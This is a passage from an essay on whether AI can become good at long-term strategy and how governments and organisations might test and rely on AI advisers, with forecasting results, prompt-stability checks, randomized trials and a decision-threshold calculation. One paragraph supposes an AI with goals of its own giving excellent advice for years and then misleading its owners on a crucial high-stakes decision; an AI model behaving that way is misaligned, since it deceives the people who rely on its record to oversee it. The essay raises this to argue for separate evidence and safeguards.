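Real strategists also have to handle people. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* lists what this involves, including predicting individuals and groups, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting the plan. It raises the possibility that an AI would need live contact with people during training to become superhuman at these things, but describes this as implausible. A model can learn a lot about people from text, but the text shows how people responded to someone else, and they might respond differently to an AI.

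### Will strategy lag behind?

Dai worries that AI will be worse at long-term strategy than at work with quick feedback. Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision-making, takes the opposite view in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). He sees no clear reason why strategic thinking should be harder to automate than software engineering or medical diagnosis.

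The commentators he trusts most rely on public information and careful analysis, and an AI could do the same. He also thinks the human standard is low. By his account, most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, and companies seldom choose them for their skill at it.

Gooen also argues that AI can improve even where checking is hard. Models have become better at writing code that is simple and easy to maintain, which no automatic test fully captures. This is a fair point, but experienced programmers can recognise tidy code within minutes and learn within months whether it was easy to maintain. Experts cannot judge a thirty-year plan that quickly, either by reading it or by seeing how it turns out.

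For strategy, he suggests testing how well an AI predicts what particular experts would conclude after careful thought, how well it plays games such as Civilization 5, and how accurately it forecasts. An AI that predicts experts perfectly will repeat their mistakes, and skill at Civilization may not carry over to real-world strategy. Forecasting is the best of the three tests, and later results support him. In early 2025, forecasting bots were 17.7 points behind professional forecasters, and they have since almost caught up.

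In mathematics, by comparison, AI has surpassed the best people and solved important open problems. Near-parity in forecasting doesn't show the lag in AI judgement that Dai predicted, because part of the future depends on chance. Even a perfect forecaster might beat the best people by only a small margin, and nobody knows how large that margin is.

Gooen and Dai are partly talking about different things. Gooen's examples include which companies should replace their chief executives and which health measures most people should take. These questions have many similar cases, and some results arrive within a few years. Dai means grand strategy, which has few cases and little feedback. AI could match good analysts on Gooen's questions while nobody can tell how well it handles grand strategy.

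In a comment on his essay, Gooen proposes a way to eventually check answers to the harder questions. People would record an AI's strategic advice today and have the most trusted AI available in ten years grade it. The later system would have information about what had happened and might reason better about what would have happened otherwise. Its grade would still be an opinion, and if it was developed from the system it was grading, it might make the same errors.

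### When to act on an AI's advice

Users' satisfaction is poor evidence that advice is good. Six people played a strategy game with Snow Globe's AI assistants in April 2025. Everyone who answered the survey afterwards agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested an option they hadn't considered. Only four people seem to have answered, judging by these fractions. Brennan and colleagues found that only one player, the most experienced with AI, had asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

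Before relying on an AI adviser, a government could at least check that its advice is stable. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* uses a good design for this. It gives every model the same crisis with the same history and changes only the language of the prompt, so the strategic situation can't explain a change in the recommendation. The government could also reword the question, add or remove a deadline, or describe its own position as the opponent's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, which matters because an adviser should recommend restraint when that is the best option. An adviser that passes all these checks can still be consistently wrong.

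Organisations that make many similar decisions can do better. A grant-maker could follow the AI's recommendation in a random half of its cases and its usual process in the rest, which would provide the comparison that strategists usually lack. Suppose the usual process succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the AI 60. With the same standards as in the test that needed 153 plans, the number of cases in each half is

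(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.10² ≈ 303.

A large foundation could manage about 600 grants in a few years, but no government will fight 600 wars.

For a decision that a government makes only once, the evidence it needs depends on how much it could lose. If good advice would gain *G* and bad advice would cost *L*, acting on it is worthwhile when the probability *p* that it is good satisfies

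*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

When the possible loss equals the possible gain, the probability of success, *p*, only has to exceed 50 per cent. When the loss is twenty times the gain, *p* must exceed 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The AI would need 62 comparable successes without a failure to establish that from its track record alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Human advisers have no such record either. If the government has to choose between two risky courses, the AI only needs to be more reliable than the adviser the government would otherwise listen to.

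A record on small decisions is also weaker evidence if the AI might behave differently when the stakes are high. A system with goals of its own could give excellent advice for years, then mislead its owners on a crucial decision. Developers would need separate evidence that this isn't happening, because they would see good advice either way. They could also test the AI on hard questions that people have already studied for years for other reasons. Such tests would be closer in difficulty to the real task, but people would still have to trust the AI on questions harder than any they had checked.

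Until such evidence exists, a government can use an AI's advice in ways that don't depend on trusting its judgement. It can ask the AI for the strongest alternative to each recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it, as Wolfe recommends for future exercises. It can try a policy in one region, or for one year, while it can still reverse the policy. It can also ask the AI to look for faults in plans written by government staff. If the AI says the ammunition on Guam would run out in the second week, staff can check the claim by counting the ammunition.
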